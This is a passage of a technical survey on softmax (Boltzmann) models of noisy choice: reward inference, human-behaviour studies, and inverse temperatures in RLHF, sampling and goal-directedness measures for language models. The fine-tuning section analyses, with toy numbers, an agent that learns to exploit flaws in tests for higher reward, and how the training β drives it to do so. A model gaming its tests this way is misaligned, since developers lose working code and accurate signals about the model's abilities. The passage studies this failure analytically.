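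They prove that the probability the model assigns to a person's mistake under the true reward shrinks exponentially as the assumed β grows. For example, suppose an observer knows that one of two drinks is better by 1, considers each equally likely to be the better one, and sees a single choice. The table gives the average log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the observer then assigns to the truth. Ignoring the choice gives a loss of 0.69.

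| True β | Observer assumes 0.1 | Observer assumes 1 | Observer assumes 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 2.69 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.0005 |

An observer that assumes a β ten times too low learns less from the demonstrator's choice than it could. If the assumed β is ten times too high, the observer becomes almost certain after one choice and is wrong 27% of the time, so it does much worse than if it had ignored the choice.

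Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend erring toward a low β. One of their arguments for this fails as stated. They claim that if a person never makes mistakes, the true reward is among the most likely ones under any assumed β. But if the true reward gap is 1, a gap of 2 makes the same correct choice more likely, so the true reward is not the most likely one unless something else limits the gap.

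The harm from a wrong β is consistent with Skalse and Abate's result that the ordering survives it, because they assume that the observer knows the person's exact choice probabilities and can give the reward any size. Under those assumptions, an observer who used β = 10 instead of 1 would infer a gap of 0.1 instead of 1 and still rank the drinks correctly. The observer in the table sees only one choice and has fixed the gap at 1, so it cannot compensate for a wrong β by inferring a different gap.

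An observer who combines several kinds of feedback cannot fully compensate for wrong values of β by rescaling the reward. Suppose a person has a β of 0.1 when demonstrating a task and 10 when comparing two finished attempts, and the true reward difference between two options is 1. If the observer assumes β = 1 for both kinds of feedback, they will infer a difference of 0.1 from the demonstrations and 10 from the comparisons, and no single reward fits both.

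In simulations, Ghosal and colleagues first estimated β from feedback on known rewards, then used the estimate to infer an unknown reward. When the simulated people followed the softmax rule, this worked about as well as using the true β. It clearly beat a default of β = 1 when people were very noisy. Demonstrations were the most informative kind of feedback at high β and comparisons at low β, probably because a noisy person choosing among all possible paths usually picks one that reveals little about the reward.

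Fitting β also helped with demonstrators who planned short-sightedly or cared mostly about the best moment, but not with those who were too optimistic or pessimistic. For strong optimism, no reward in a large sample made the softmax model fit the behaviour well. Softmax can fit any policy with positive probabilities when rewards are unrestricted, so the poor fit must come from restricting rewards to depend only on the colours of the grid squares. For extreme short-sightedness, the model instead fitted the behaviour well under every reward in the sample, so the observer could not tell which was true.

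Ghosal and colleagues also ran a study with seven people, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five assigned rewards. For each reward, they estimated β from the feedback on the other four. The fitted β gave better results than β = 1 for demonstrations and similar results for comparisons, where people made few errors. The fitted β helped especially when the program could choose which kind of feedback to request.

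The researchers assigned the rewards, so they could check the inferred rewards against them, which is rarely possible with real preferences. But they deliberately made the controls slippery, which added random error to the demonstrations. β describes random error well, so the study provides less evidence about systematic mistakes.

### Worst cases and typical cases

Simulations give seemingly conflicting results on how much the softmax assumption impairs reward inference from biased demonstrators, but their setups differed. Chan and colleagues fixed β at 10, and most of their biased demonstrators chose the action that was best by their own distorted standards. Ghosal and colleagues fitted β, and their biased demonstrators also made random errors, which a fitted β can account for.

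Fitting β also reduces the damage by making the observer more cautious. In the grid-world example, the odds against the short-sighted walk are exp(30) to 1 at β = 10 but only about 1.35 to 1 at β = 0.1. At the lower value, the observer no longer rules out the true rewards, but it still cannot tell that the person overlooked the large reward. This is consistent with the large gap that Ghosal and colleagues often found between an observer with a fitted β and one that knew the bias.

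A more important difference from Skalse and Abate's theorems is that each unknown reward in Chan and colleagues' random environments could take only four values, and the observer knew the discount factor and the probabilities of events. The candidates always included the true reward, which nobody can guarantee for a real person, and excluded the enormous rewards that nearly cancel. The finding that a roughly correct model of a bias is often good enough is therefore compatible with the theorems, but it may not hold for richer sets of rewards.

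Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) also studied how sensitive reward inference is to a wrong model. According to Skalse and Abate, Hong and co-authors assumed that a single reward fits the behaviour best, and many of their results require strong log-concavity. Under this condition, the logarithm of the likelihood curves downwards everywhere at or above some fixed rate, so a small change in its slope can move the peak only a short way. Skalse and Abate object that many rewards usually fit equally well, and that Hong and co-authors leave open whether strong log-concavity normally holds. They also criticize measuring errors by the plain numerical distance between rewards, which can be small even when two rewards represent opposite preferences.

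An observer can choose one of the compatible rewards by preferring small ones. For the dental patient, the smallest reward that fits, measured by the sum of squares, values the visit at 1.2 and healthy teeth at 1.1. If the true discount factor is 0.89 instead of 0.90, going is still worth 2.19, so the error in discounting has almost no effect. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analyzes a method that also selects one compatible reward, using a least-squares rule, and proves bounds on how far an estimate from limited data can be from that reward.

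That reward can still be wrong. If the patient dislikes visits by 6.8 and goes only to protect their teeth, the observer will infer that the patient enjoys the dentist, however much data it has on ordinary check-ups. A robot that relied on this inference would keep booking visits after the pill had made them unnecessary.

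## How well the softmax model describes people

An observer who infers rewards with the softmax rule relies on it to describe people's mistakes correctly. To test whether it does, researchers need to fix or restrict the rewards in advance, because with unrestricted rewards the rule can fit any behaviour that gives every action a positive probability. Some studies assign people a goal. Others let the reward depend on only a few features and test the fitted model on new choices. In chess, researchers can use engines, programs that estimate how good each move is.

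### What the rule predicts at a finite β

With known utilities and a fixed β, the softmax rule makes four predictions:

- Costlier mistakes are rarer. At β = 1, for every 100 times a person picks the best option, they pick an option worse by 1 about 37 times, one worse by 2 about 14 times and one worse by 3 about 5 times.
- Equally costly mistakes are equally common.
- Mistakes on separate occasions are independent. Someone who took the wrong road yesterday is no more likely to take it today.
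- The same β describes the person in other tasks, as long as the utilities are in the same units.

Each prediction can fail while the others hold. For example, a person with a bad habit may repeat the same mistake every day and still make fewer serious mistakes than minor ones. The first prediction is also not specific to softmax, since normally distributed noise also makes serious mistakes rarer than minor ones.

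### Taxi routes in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues applied the softmax rule to whole routes and tested the resulting model on 25 taxi drivers. Over 12 weeks, GPS devices recorded more than 100,000 miles of driving, which the researchers divided into about 13,000 trips. They discarded roughly 30% as too short, too cyclic or too noisy, fitted the model to a fifth of the rest and tested it on the remaining 7,403 trips. The model computes a route's cost from 22 features, such as the miles of each type of road and the number of hard left turns. A route's probability is proportional to exp(−cost), with β absorbed into the cost.

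They compared this model with three others. One always predicts the fastest route. Another, maximum margin planning, looks for costs that make the drivers' routes clearly better than every alternative. The third, the junction rule, applies softmax at each turn.

| Model | Average share of route matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log probability of the driver's route |
|---|---|---|---|
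| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% | none |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% | none |
| Softmax at each junction | 77.3% | 50.4% | −7.91 |
| Softmax over whole routes | 78.8% | 53.0% | −6.85 |

The first two columns of results provide little evidence about how drivers err, because they score only each model's most likely route. Softmax over whole routes gives the lowest-cost route the highest probability at every positive β, so a perfect maximizer with the same costs would get the same scores. The ten-point gain over the fastest route shows that the fitted costs describe drivers' preferences better than travel time does. Softmax probably helped fit the costs, since maximum margin planning has trouble when no costs make the observed routes optimal.

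The last column does test the probabilities. If the logarithms are natural, the whole-route model typically gave the driver's actual route a probability of about 1 in 940, and the junction rule gave it about 1 in 2,700. This is good evidence for applying softmax to whole routes. The zero-temperature limit could not have provided it, because both models have the same limit. But the comparison includes no other kind of noise, so it does not show that softmax describes drivers better than, say, normal noise.

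A companion study by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, compared softmax over routes with models that have no rewards. Each model predicted 55,725 turns by the same drivers, given the destination. Markov models, which use counts of what drivers did at the same intersection in similar circumstances, got at most 86.2% of the turns right. The softmax model got 91.0% right, or 93.2% when its rewards also depended on traffic reports, the time of day and the day of the week.

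The study also had the models guess a driver's destination from the start of a trip. After a tenth of the trip, the softmax model's most probable destination was off by 11.2 km on average, while the probability-weighted average of all destinations was off by 6.7 km. The best rival was off by 7.7 km. The softmax probabilities therefore contained useful information beyond the model's best guess, although they also drew on how often drivers visited each destination. After 80% of the trip, the advantage over the rival had disappeared.

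In these studies, one set of costs and one noise level, fitted to some trips, predicted trips to other destinations well. This is only modest support for a β that carries over, because all the trips are the same kind of task.

It is less clear that the noise represents mistakes. The researchers fitted one set of costs to all 25 drivers, so the model's randomness also covers differences in taste. In their survey of 21 students about a familiar trip, no more than 8 preferred the same route under any one set of conditions, and 15 changed their choice with the time of day or the weather. A route with low probability under the model may be the one the driver wanted. The fitted noise level therefore doesn't measure how careless any particular driver is.

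### Repeated mistakes

In an example from *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, a commuter has walked to work by route A on each of the last four days, although route B is shorter. Suppose that B is worth 1 more than A and β = 2. The softmax rule gives A a probability of 12% on the fifth day, the same as on the first, because it treats each day's choice as independent. Most people would expect the commuter to take A again.

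Laidlaw and Dragan's alternative applies the exponential to policies instead of single choices. In this example, a policy is the probability p of taking A on any given day. A policy's weight is exp(β × its expected reward) times a base weight of p^(α−1) × (1−p)^(α−1). When α is small, the base weight favours policies that nearly always make the same choice. With α = 0.2, the value they used in most of their experiments, the model gives A a probability of 20% on the first day. After four days of choosing A, the probability rises to 93%.

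If β grows while the four observations stay the same, this model's probability that the commuter will take B also approaches 1. The two models therefore make the same prediction in the zero-temperature limit, although their predictions for the fifth day are completely different at β = 2.

Laidlaw and Dragan compared the models on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. The recordings covered three kitchen layouts, and each game lasted about three minutes. Each model predicted a player's next action from the game so far, with the goal of the game as the known reward. The softmax model did no better than random guessing on any layout. The policy model did nearly as well as a network trained to imitate other people's games, even though it had seen no human play except the game in progress. Its predictions were best with α = 0.2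 and worse with α = 1, which assumes players are less consistent.

The softmax model might have done better with another β. Laidlaw and Dragan did not fit β to the players but set it to 10, below which a softmax player earned almost nothing. With β = 0 the model guesses at random, so a fitted β could not have done worse than random guessing on the data used to fit it. But a softmax player with a β much below 10 would deliver hardly any soup, so it would also be a poor model of people who can play the game.

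Most of the recorded actions were "stay", meaning the player did nothing, and this also affected the scores. A model that adapted to each player but did not use the reward scored almost as well as the policy model, largely by predicting "stay". When Laidlaw and Dragan left these actions out, that model did badly and softmax improved, but the policy model and the imitation network still did better than softmax. It therefore helps to know both what people are trying to do and what they have done before, but the softmax rule uses only the first.

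Laidlaw and Dragan also trained artificial partners to play alongside each model of a human, and tested them with a simulated player that imitated real people. Partners trained with the policy model did better on all three layouts than those trained with softmax. However, partners that could remember the player's earlier actions did about as well as those that could not. Laidlaw and Dragan suspect that partners with memory are harder to train. Most of the benefit may also have come from practising with many different simulated players, not from anticipating repeated mistakes.

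People can also make several related mistakes within one plan. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* considers a taxi driver who knows the way to their workplace and reaches a nearby address by going to work first. The softmax rule treats each wrong turn as a separate accident, even though they all have the same cause. Like Laidlaw and Dragan, Cundy and Filan keep the rule's exponential but change what the person chooses between, adding familiar routines, such as driving to work, to the single steps. In a game where players move between Wikipedia articles by following links, their model guessed the players' target articles considerably more accurately than a model with single steps only.

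### One route on the left, three on the right

The earlier example of ten identical buses shows that softmax gives similar options too high a combined probability. In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) tested whether people choose paths as softmax predicts.

Bobu and colleagues asked people to pick a route around an obstacle on a grid. Of the 40 people who saw one good route on each side, 47.5% went left. Another 37 people saw the same two routes plus two more on the right, all equally long, and 41% of them went left. The softmax rule, applied to the first group's preferences, predicts 23%. Bobu and colleagues' own model, LESS, predicts 47.5% because it divides each route's weight by a measure of how many similar routes there are, so the three routes on the right count as one.

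Bobu and colleagues report that this result differs significantly from the softmax prediction but not from that of their own model, LESS. The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because their test treats the first group's 47.5% (19 of 40 people) as exact. If we allow for sampling error in both groups, the difference from the softmax prediction has a p-value of about 0.08, and the data favour LESS over softmax by about 4 to 1.

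LESS can also be written as a free-energy rule, with a default distribution that gives a route less weight when its group contains many routes. Raising β would not correct for a bad default, because the routes are about equally good.

Neither model explains why people in the second group chose one of the three right-hand routes more often than the other two. Bobu and colleagues suggest that people cared about something the models left out, such as distance from the obstacle. Equally long routes may not have seemed equally good to them, so their preference is only weak evidence against the prediction that equally bad mistakes are equally common.

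Bobu and colleagues then had 12 people guide a robot arm that carried a mug. In one task, they had to keep the mug away from a laptop. A program cannot list every path the arm could take, so it has to compare each demonstration with a sample of paths. When the samples in the laptop task contained fewer than 300 paths, the rewards inferred from a single demonstration varied more from sample to sample under softmax than under LESS. When the program combined all 12 demonstrations, softmax was more consistent. Nobody knew the participants' exact preferences, so the study could test the models' consistency but not their accuracy.

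### Chess players and weakened engines

Chess engines play far better than people, so programmers often weaken them for human opponents, usually by limiting how many moves ahead they search. Like β, search depth is a single setting that moves the player towards perfection. McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) asked in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* whether engines weakened this way make the kinds of mistakes people make.

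One study tested 15 versions of Stockfish, a leading chess engine, each limited to a different search depth. Each version predicted the moves of players in nine skill bands, with about 500,000 positions per band. At almost every skill level, stronger versions predicted people's moves better, even though they played far better than those people, so the weaker versions did not match the weaker players.

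McIlroy-Young and colleagues also tested Leela, an engine that learns by playing against itself, and weakened it by stopping its training early. Leela predicted human moves better than Stockfish did, but each version was about equally accurate for players of all skill levels. They then trained networks of a similar design, called Maia, on games between people. Maia was much more accurate than either engine, and each of its nine versions was most accurate for players near the skill level it was trained on.

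The Maia study did not test the softmax rule, but its results bear on it. Under softmax, the best move is the most likely one at every positive β. A softmax model that used Stockfish's estimates as utilities would therefore predict the same move as Stockfish in every position and match people's moves equally often. Maia matches them much more often, so there must be many positions in which people tend to play something other than the move Stockfish rates best.

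This counts against softmax only if the engine's estimate is the right measure of what a move is worth. A sacrifice that wins with perfect play may be a bad choice for someone who will probably miss the follow-up. A softmax model that allowed for the player's later mistakes, as the causal entropy model does, could predict a safer move. Whether it would predict human moves nearly as well as Maia does is an open question.

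In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) trained a network called Allie on 91 million games from the website Lichess. On 884,049 test positions, it predicted 55.7% of human moves, compared with 51.6% for Maia. Allie's input includes the full sequence of earlier moves, and Maia's doesn't. If mistakes were independent, earlier moves would do little to improve predictions once the position and the player's rating were known. Zhang and colleagues say that the history improves predictions, but Allie also differs from Maia in its design and training data, so the four-point gain doesn't by itself show that mistakes are dependent.

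Allie also predicts how long people think, and they usually think longer in critical positions. In the puzzle experiment described earlier, people with more time had a higher fitted β. If the same is true in chess, a player's β changes from move to move within a game.

### The default or the exponential?

The free-energy rule can combine human habits with the value of a move. The default distribution can be a network that imitates people, and the utility can be the chance of winning. Jacob and colleagues tried something close to this in chess and Go in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021). Their program searched ahead for good moves but also favoured moves that an imitation network predicted people would make.

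The search matched people's moves more often than the imitation network alone did, and it assigned more accurate probabilities to their possible moves. In chess, the improvement was larger for players rated higher than those whose games the network was trained on. The free-energy rule predicts this, since a stronger player should have a higher β and depart further from the default towards the best move.

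Most of the predictive accuracy probably comes from the default. Maia, which imitates people without searching, already predicted their moves far more accurately than the engines' search did. Adding search then corrects the default for the value of the moves.

The exponential form deserves much less credit, because other formulas would give nearly the same predictions. Suppose that an imitation network gives three moves probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and that their chances of winning are 0.50, 0.55 and 0.45. With β = 5, the free-energy rule changes the probabilities to 48%, 37% and 15%. Now replace its penalty with (1/β) D(p0‖p), the same divergence with the two distributions swapped. The best policy is then

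p(x) = p0(x) / (β × (ν − U(x))),

where ν is the number above every utility that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This formula contains no exponential, yet it gives 47%, 37% and 15%. It also becomes perfect maximization as β grows, as long as the default includes the best move.

The two formulas differ more in the probabilities they give to blunders. If the third move's chance of winning is 0.10 instead of 0.45, the free-energy rule gives the move a probability of 3.0% and the alternative gives it 6.7%. A test of the exponential form would therefore have to measure how often people make large mistakes, because an average over all moves mixes these with many positions in which the formulas agree. The search program that Jacob and colleagues used in chess and Go does not compute the exponential formula either. It spends more of its search on moves that look good or that the imitation network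 rates as likely.

### Gambles with an obvious answer

Choices between gambles can also distinguish softmax from other kinds of noise. The Danish experiment described earlier could not show which kind is correct, but pairs in which one gamble is plainly better provide a sharper test.

Suppose one coin flip decides two gambles. Heads pays $10 in the first and $10.50 in the second, and tails pays nothing in either. For someone who cares only about the average payout, the second gamble is worth $0.25 more. With β = 1 per dollar, the softmax rule predicts that this person picks the first gamble 44% of the time. If the noise is in the person's risk aversion instead, they never pick the first gamble, because everyone who prefers more money prefers the second.

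People sometimes choose a plainly worse option, as Apesteguia and Ballester accept, but 44% seems far too high for such an easy choice. People could well make that many mistakes if the same $0.25 difference were harder to see, as it would be between gambles with six prizes each. If so, equally costly mistakes are not equally common, and the β that fits the hard choice will not fit the easy one. Laury and Holt's experiment also suggests this, since higher payoffs did not make choices less variable.

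### A rough model that needs little data

Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, argue that the usual models of human feedback are too simple. They say the assumption that people are noisy but unbiased "is, of course, wrong". In their view, a realistic model must be personal, because an expert can give near-optimal demonstrations where a novice can't; contextual, because a doctor may judge an AI system's information more carefully than someone using a phone assistant; and dynamic, because people get tired or learn as they go.

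A modeller could handle some of this by letting β vary, with a higher value for the expert and a lower one for someone tired. But no value of β can represent errors that are consistently biased in one direction. Lindner and El-Assady offer no new data, and they criticize an existing benchmark of simulated human errors because it isn't based on human data either. They mainly call for research into how people actually give feedback.

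The main defence of simple models is that they make learning tractable. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the Boltzmann model has critics but has proved useful in practice.

The taxi data show why a simple model can be the better choice. Ziebart and colleagues found that a Markov model's accuracy at predicting turns fell from 85.8% to 79.3% when it used the last 100 road segments instead of only the last one. The extra information should in principle have helped, but the model rarely had enough matching examples. Dividing the map into four million possible destinations reduced its accuracy to 59.3%. The softmax model could use the exact destination without this problem because it had learned which road features drivers prefer and could apply those preferences to roads they had seldom taken.

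These predictions are the best evidence in this section for the softmax rule at a finite β. Together with the rule's success across the 466 experimental games, they show that it can predict much behaviour with few adjustable parameters. None of this evidence depends on the zero-temperature limit. The taxi drivers often took routes that were second-best under the model, and the model's scores measure how well it predicted those choices. Those scores would be the same even if the model did not approach perfect maximization as β grew.

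The strength of this defence depends on what other models are available. With 91 million recorded chess games, a network can learn people's typical mistakes directly, so there is little reason to accept a rough model. For a new task with almost no recordings, an imitation network has too little to learn from, and a model based on rewards may be the only practical choice. But that model need not be softmax. In Overcooked, Laidlaw and Dragan's policy model used the same known reward as softmax, needed no earlier recordings of people and predicted their actions much better, though it took much more computation.

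## Softmax and free-energy models of AI agents

Researchers can only estimate β for a person, but the developers of an AI agent built on a language model choose two inverse temperatures. The training β sets how far training may move the model from its earlier behaviour. The sampling β sets how randomly the finished model picks each word. Researchers who study the agent's choices from outside estimate a third number, the fitted β, as they would for a person. The three have different effects and different limits, but they are easy to confuse because they all enter a softmax formula in the same place.

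### Rewards from comparisons

Developers often train agents on a reward learned from people. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual two steps of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters first compare pairs of examples of the agent's behaviour, and a program fits a reward function to their preferences. The agent then trains to earn a high reward.

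The first step usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, in which a rater prefers x to y with probability

P(x over y) = 1/(1 + exp(−β × (r(x) − r(y)))).

This is the softmax rule for two options, with r as the reward and β describing the rater.

The formula implies that odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If raters prefer x to y 75% of the time and y to z 75% of the time, both odds are 3 to 1, so they should prefer x to z at 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. Real groups can violate this badly. Suppose raters make no random errors, and a third of them rank three answers A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same reward and predicts an even split in every comparison.

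Dandekar and colleagues examine a different failure, in which raters misjudge what the agent can do. In their example, a safe action leads to a reward of 0, while a risky one leads to a second choice, where the agent can win 10 or lose 10. A rater who expects the agent to make the second choice correctly 90% of the time values the risky action at 8. If the trained agent will choose correctly only 30% of the time, the risky action is worth −4. This rater prefers the risky action 69% of the time at β = 0.1 and almost always at β = 1, so a higher β makes the rater repeat the mistake more consistently.

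Their human study found that raters' preferences changed significantly when the researchers influenced the raters' beliefs about the agent's abilities. They also prove that if a rater's estimate of one action's long-run value is off by δ, the trained agent loses at most δ/(1 − γ) in expected reward, where γ is the discount factor. The proof assumes that β goes to infinity. This zero-temperature limit removes all noise from the preferences, which isolates the effect of the false belief.

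### The penalty in fine-tuning

In the second step, developers often train the model to maximize the average reward minus a penalty, which is 1/β times the model's KL divergence from the original model. Papers on fine-tuning often use β for the penalty's weight, which is 1/β here. This is the free-energy objective with the original model as p0, so its ideal solution gives each response x a probability proportional to p0(x)exp(βr(x)).

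Suppose the agent has to write a program. Honest work earns a reward of 5, and exploiting a flaw in the tests earns 10 without solving the problem. The original model uses the exploit once in 1,000 attempts and otherwise works honestly. In the ideal solution, the odds of the exploit against honest work are (0.001/0.999) × exp(5β). The exploit has a probability of about 1% at β = 0.5, 13% at β = 1 and 96% at β = 2. The two are equally likely at β = 1.38.

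A developer cannot avoid the exploit simply by choosing a small β, because the penalty also slows down the improvements that the developer wants. Suppose the original model does careless work, worth 3, half the time, honest work 49.9% of the time and the exploit 0.1% of the time. The ideal solutions are:

| Training β | Honest work | Careless work | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.9% | 50% | 0.1% |
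| 0.5 | 72% | 26% | 2% |
| 0.75 | 76% | 17% | 7% |
| 1 | 70% | 9% | 21% |
| 2 | 2% | 0.04% | 98% |

The share of honest work never rises above about 76%. In the zero-temperature limit, the agent maximizes the training reward and exploits the tests every time, which is the worst result for the developer. The penalty helps here by keeping the agent away from that limit.

### Why training may stop short

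The formula describes the best policy under the objective, and a trained network need not reach it. Part of the difficulty is that a language model writes one word at a time. (Strictly, it writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Let Z(t) be the average of exp(β × reward) over all the ways the original model would complete a text t. In the ideal solution, the probability of the next word w after t is

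p0(w|t) × Z(t followed by w)/Z(t).

To follow this exactly, the network would have to represent how every possible opening affects the rewards of everything that could follow. Any training run covers only a tiny fraction of these openings, so the network has to generalize from those.

The agent also learns mostly from what it happens to try during training. If the exploit has a probability of 0.001 on each attempt, there is a 61% chance that it never appears in 500 attempts. Until it appears, the agent gets no direct reward for it, whatever the value of β. The result therefore depends on luck and the length of training as well as on β.

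Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *The Hot Mess of AI* that language models are not optimizers before reinforcement learning and have to learn to act as optimizers. Behaviour that optimizes one fixed objective is extremely rare among all the ways a complex system could behave, so they expect it only after considerable effort. This is a reason not to assume that training produces behaviour that fits the formula, although it does not establish how far a particular model is from it.

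An agent that earns a high training reward may still be pursuing something other than that reward. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, warn against confusing the reward models used in RLHF with a language model's own values. An agent trained to pass tests might aim to pass tests, to please whoever reads the code or to produce code that resembles its training examples. These aims can lead to the same behaviour in training but different behaviour in a new setting.

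Comparing the trained model with the original is not enough to determine the reward used in training because, as with the diner, any policy is exactly optimal for the reward log(p(x)/p0(x))/β. Suppose the training β is 1 and training stops when the model uses the exploit 5% of the time. An observer who assumes that training reached its optimum would calculate that the reward for the exploit was 4.0 higher than the reward for honest work, when it was actually 5 higher.

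### Sampling the next word

A trained language model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit. The sampler picks a word with probability proportional to exp(β × its logit). At β = 1 it uses the model's probabilities unchanged, and as β goes to infinity, the probability of picking the most likely word approaches 1. Developers usually specify the sampling temperature, 1/β, so a temperature of 2 means β = 0.5.

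*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) interprets the logits of the words "A" and "B" as the utilities of two options and the temperature as the scale of the noise. To guard against the reversals that Apesteguia and Ballester found, the study requires an option's value to change linearly with the risk-aversion parameter. The interpretation is reasonable when one word states the whole decision. But logits measure how likely a word is to come next, which can depend on habit, grammar or the word's position in a list as well as on what it would bring about.

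In the exploit example, suppose that a single word commits the agent to the exploit or to honest work, and that training has reached its ideal solution at a training β of 1. At a sampling β of 1, the agent exploits the tests 13% of the time. Doubling the training β alone raises this to 96%, while doubling the sampling β alone lowers it to 2.2%. The effects differ because the training β multiplies only the reward, while the sampling β multiplies the whole logit, including the part that comes from the original model.

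The limits also differ. Sampling at zero temperature makes the agent predictable but does not ensure that it chooses the best outcome. When sampled this way, an agent trained with β below 1.38 never uses the exploit, even though the exploit has the higher reward, while an agent trained with β above 1.38 always uses it.

Lowering the temperature also causes a problem when several texts express the same decision. Suppose one string of words for answer A has probability 0.4, and three strings for answer B have probability 0.2 each. At β = 1 the model gives B 60% of the time, although the most likely single string gives A. If each string starts with a different word that determines the rest, A's share rises from 40% at β = 1 to 57% at β = 2 and 91% at β = 5. If the three strings for B instead share their first word, that word has probability 0.6, and B's share rises to 88% at β = 5. The effect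 of lowering the temperature therefore depends on wording that is unrelated to either answer's merits, much as the driver's choice of route depended on which routes shared a road.

### Does sampling temperature change decisions?

*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), an early experiment, found that sampling temperature had little effect on how rationally a GPT model made budget decisions. The researchers tested temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1, which correspond to β = ∞, 2 and 1, and scored how closely the model's choices fitted the maximization of some utility function. Neither the scores nor the average estimated preferences changed with temperature, but invalid responses increased to 4.7% at a temperature of 0.5 and 9.8% at 1. The scores fell when the decisions were presented as a choice from 11 listed options.

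The scores did not fall as the temperature rose, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that sampling temperature measures an agent's rationality. Most likely, the words that determined the choices were already very probable, so the extra randomness mostly affected how the model worded its answers. However, the scores cover only valid answers and come from a model that is several years old.

Recent studies, including *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026), test language models in games where an agent sometimes needs to be unpredictable. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) tested six models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, on a version of lopsided matching pennies. The row player's prize for matching on top was k times a base prize. In the Nash equilibrium, the row player chooses top with probability 1/2 at every k,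 and the column player chooses left with probability 1/k.

Sampling at a temperature of 1 did not make the models' decisions random. When Gemma 4 reasoned before answering, it chose top in all 40 replies for 65 of the 72 prompt versions with k = 4 or 8. The wording of its reasoning could vary between replies, but the reasoning nearly always led to the same action.

At k = 2 the two actions were equally attractive to the row player, and Gemma 4 chose whichever one the prompt listed first in all 1,440 replies. Foster had listed each action first equally often, so the pooled data show an even split. A researcher who saw only the pooled data would think the model was mixing its actions perfectly, even though the list order predicted every choice.

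In a separate task, Foster told the models to choose one letter with a stated probability. None did so reliably without a tool, even when shown their previous choices. With a random number generator, their choices came much closer to the stated probabilities. If sampling temperature controlled the randomness of decisions, the models should not have needed the generator.

### Goal-directedness as a softmax fit

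Researchers who want to know what an agent is trying to do can fit β to its behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this into a measure of how strongly behaviour suggests a goal. They choose a utility function, find the β at which the maximum causal entropy model best predicts the agent, and compare its predictions with uniform random guessing. For a single decision with n actions, the score is

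the highest average, over all β, of log P(action) − log(1/n).

In their example, a mouse sees whether a piece of cheese is on the left or the right. Getting the cheese has utility 1 and missing it has utility −1. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time has a best-fitting β of log(2) = 0.69, and its score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese has an infinite best-fitting β, but its score is 0.69, the maximum for two actions.

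The method solves the problem of units, because doubling every utility halves the best-fitting β and leaves the score unchanged. Because a large negative β perfectly predicts a mouse that always avoids the cheese, that mouse also scores 0.69, so the score does not measure success. MacDermott and colleagues chose this deliberately, since such consistent failure is unlikely to be an accident, but they note that it could be given a negative score instead.

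They tested the measure in a small grid world with a goal, a cliff and wind that sometimes blew the agent towards the cliff. The score fell towards zero as the agent took more of its actions at random. In a second test, the agent always acted optimally while the researchers enlarged the goal. The score for the true reward fell, because reaching a larger goal is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. The score stayed high when the method could instead search for any utility function over places in the grid. The agent always went to the nearest part of the goal, so a narrower goal explained its behaviour better than the real one.

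These tests used random errors and perfect play, but a consistent error can also make an agent look aimless. Suppose a mouse always turns left, wherever the cheese is. It gets the cheese half the time, so the best-fitting β is 0 and its score for cheese is 0, the same as for a mouse that chooses at random. If the researcher measures the mouse's position instead, its score for being on the left is 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues accept this limitation and describe the score as the evidence that a given set of variables provides about an agent's goals.

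Choosing the variables is especially difficult for language models. If the utility function is flexible enough, any deterministic agent gets the highest possible score on its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that scoring a language model on the text it produces would reveal little. A useful test would have to score the model's effects on something outside the text, and researchers would have to be able to run other policies in the same environment. Even then, two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if an early difference leads them to different situations.

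### Fitting language models in games

In games, the payoffs provide the utilities. In *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested 22 language models on 13 games, running each game 30 times at a sampling temperature of 1. They fitted truncated QRE, which combines the softmax rule with the cognitive hierarchy. In this model, τ is the average number of steps that players reason ahead, and a player who reasons k steps has β = γk, where γ is a second parameter they use to account for the game's context.

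The estimates of τ varied widely from game to game. OpenAI's o1 had the highest τ in the basic competitive game, 4.7, but only 0.14 in the basic game that mixed cooperation and conflict. DeepSeek-R1 had 0.08 in the first and 2.7 in the second. Jia and colleagues conclude that reasoning ability depends on context. The variation means that neither model has a single τ that would predict its play in a new game. Jia and colleagues estimated both parameters separately for each game, a practice that Haile and colleagues warned about in studies of people.

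Some estimates seem to depend on the fitting procedure. In one coordination game, six of the 22 models have exactly the same τ, 4.225. If a model with two actions makes the same choice in all 30 runs, and the analyst sums over reasoning levels only up to level 10 without rescaling their probabilities, the likelihood is highest at τ = (10!/2)^(1/10) ≈ 4.225. A smaller τ puts more weight on random players, and a larger one puts more weight on levels that the sum leaves out. If the six estimates arose this way, they show only that the models were consistent, and a different cut-off would have given a different τ.

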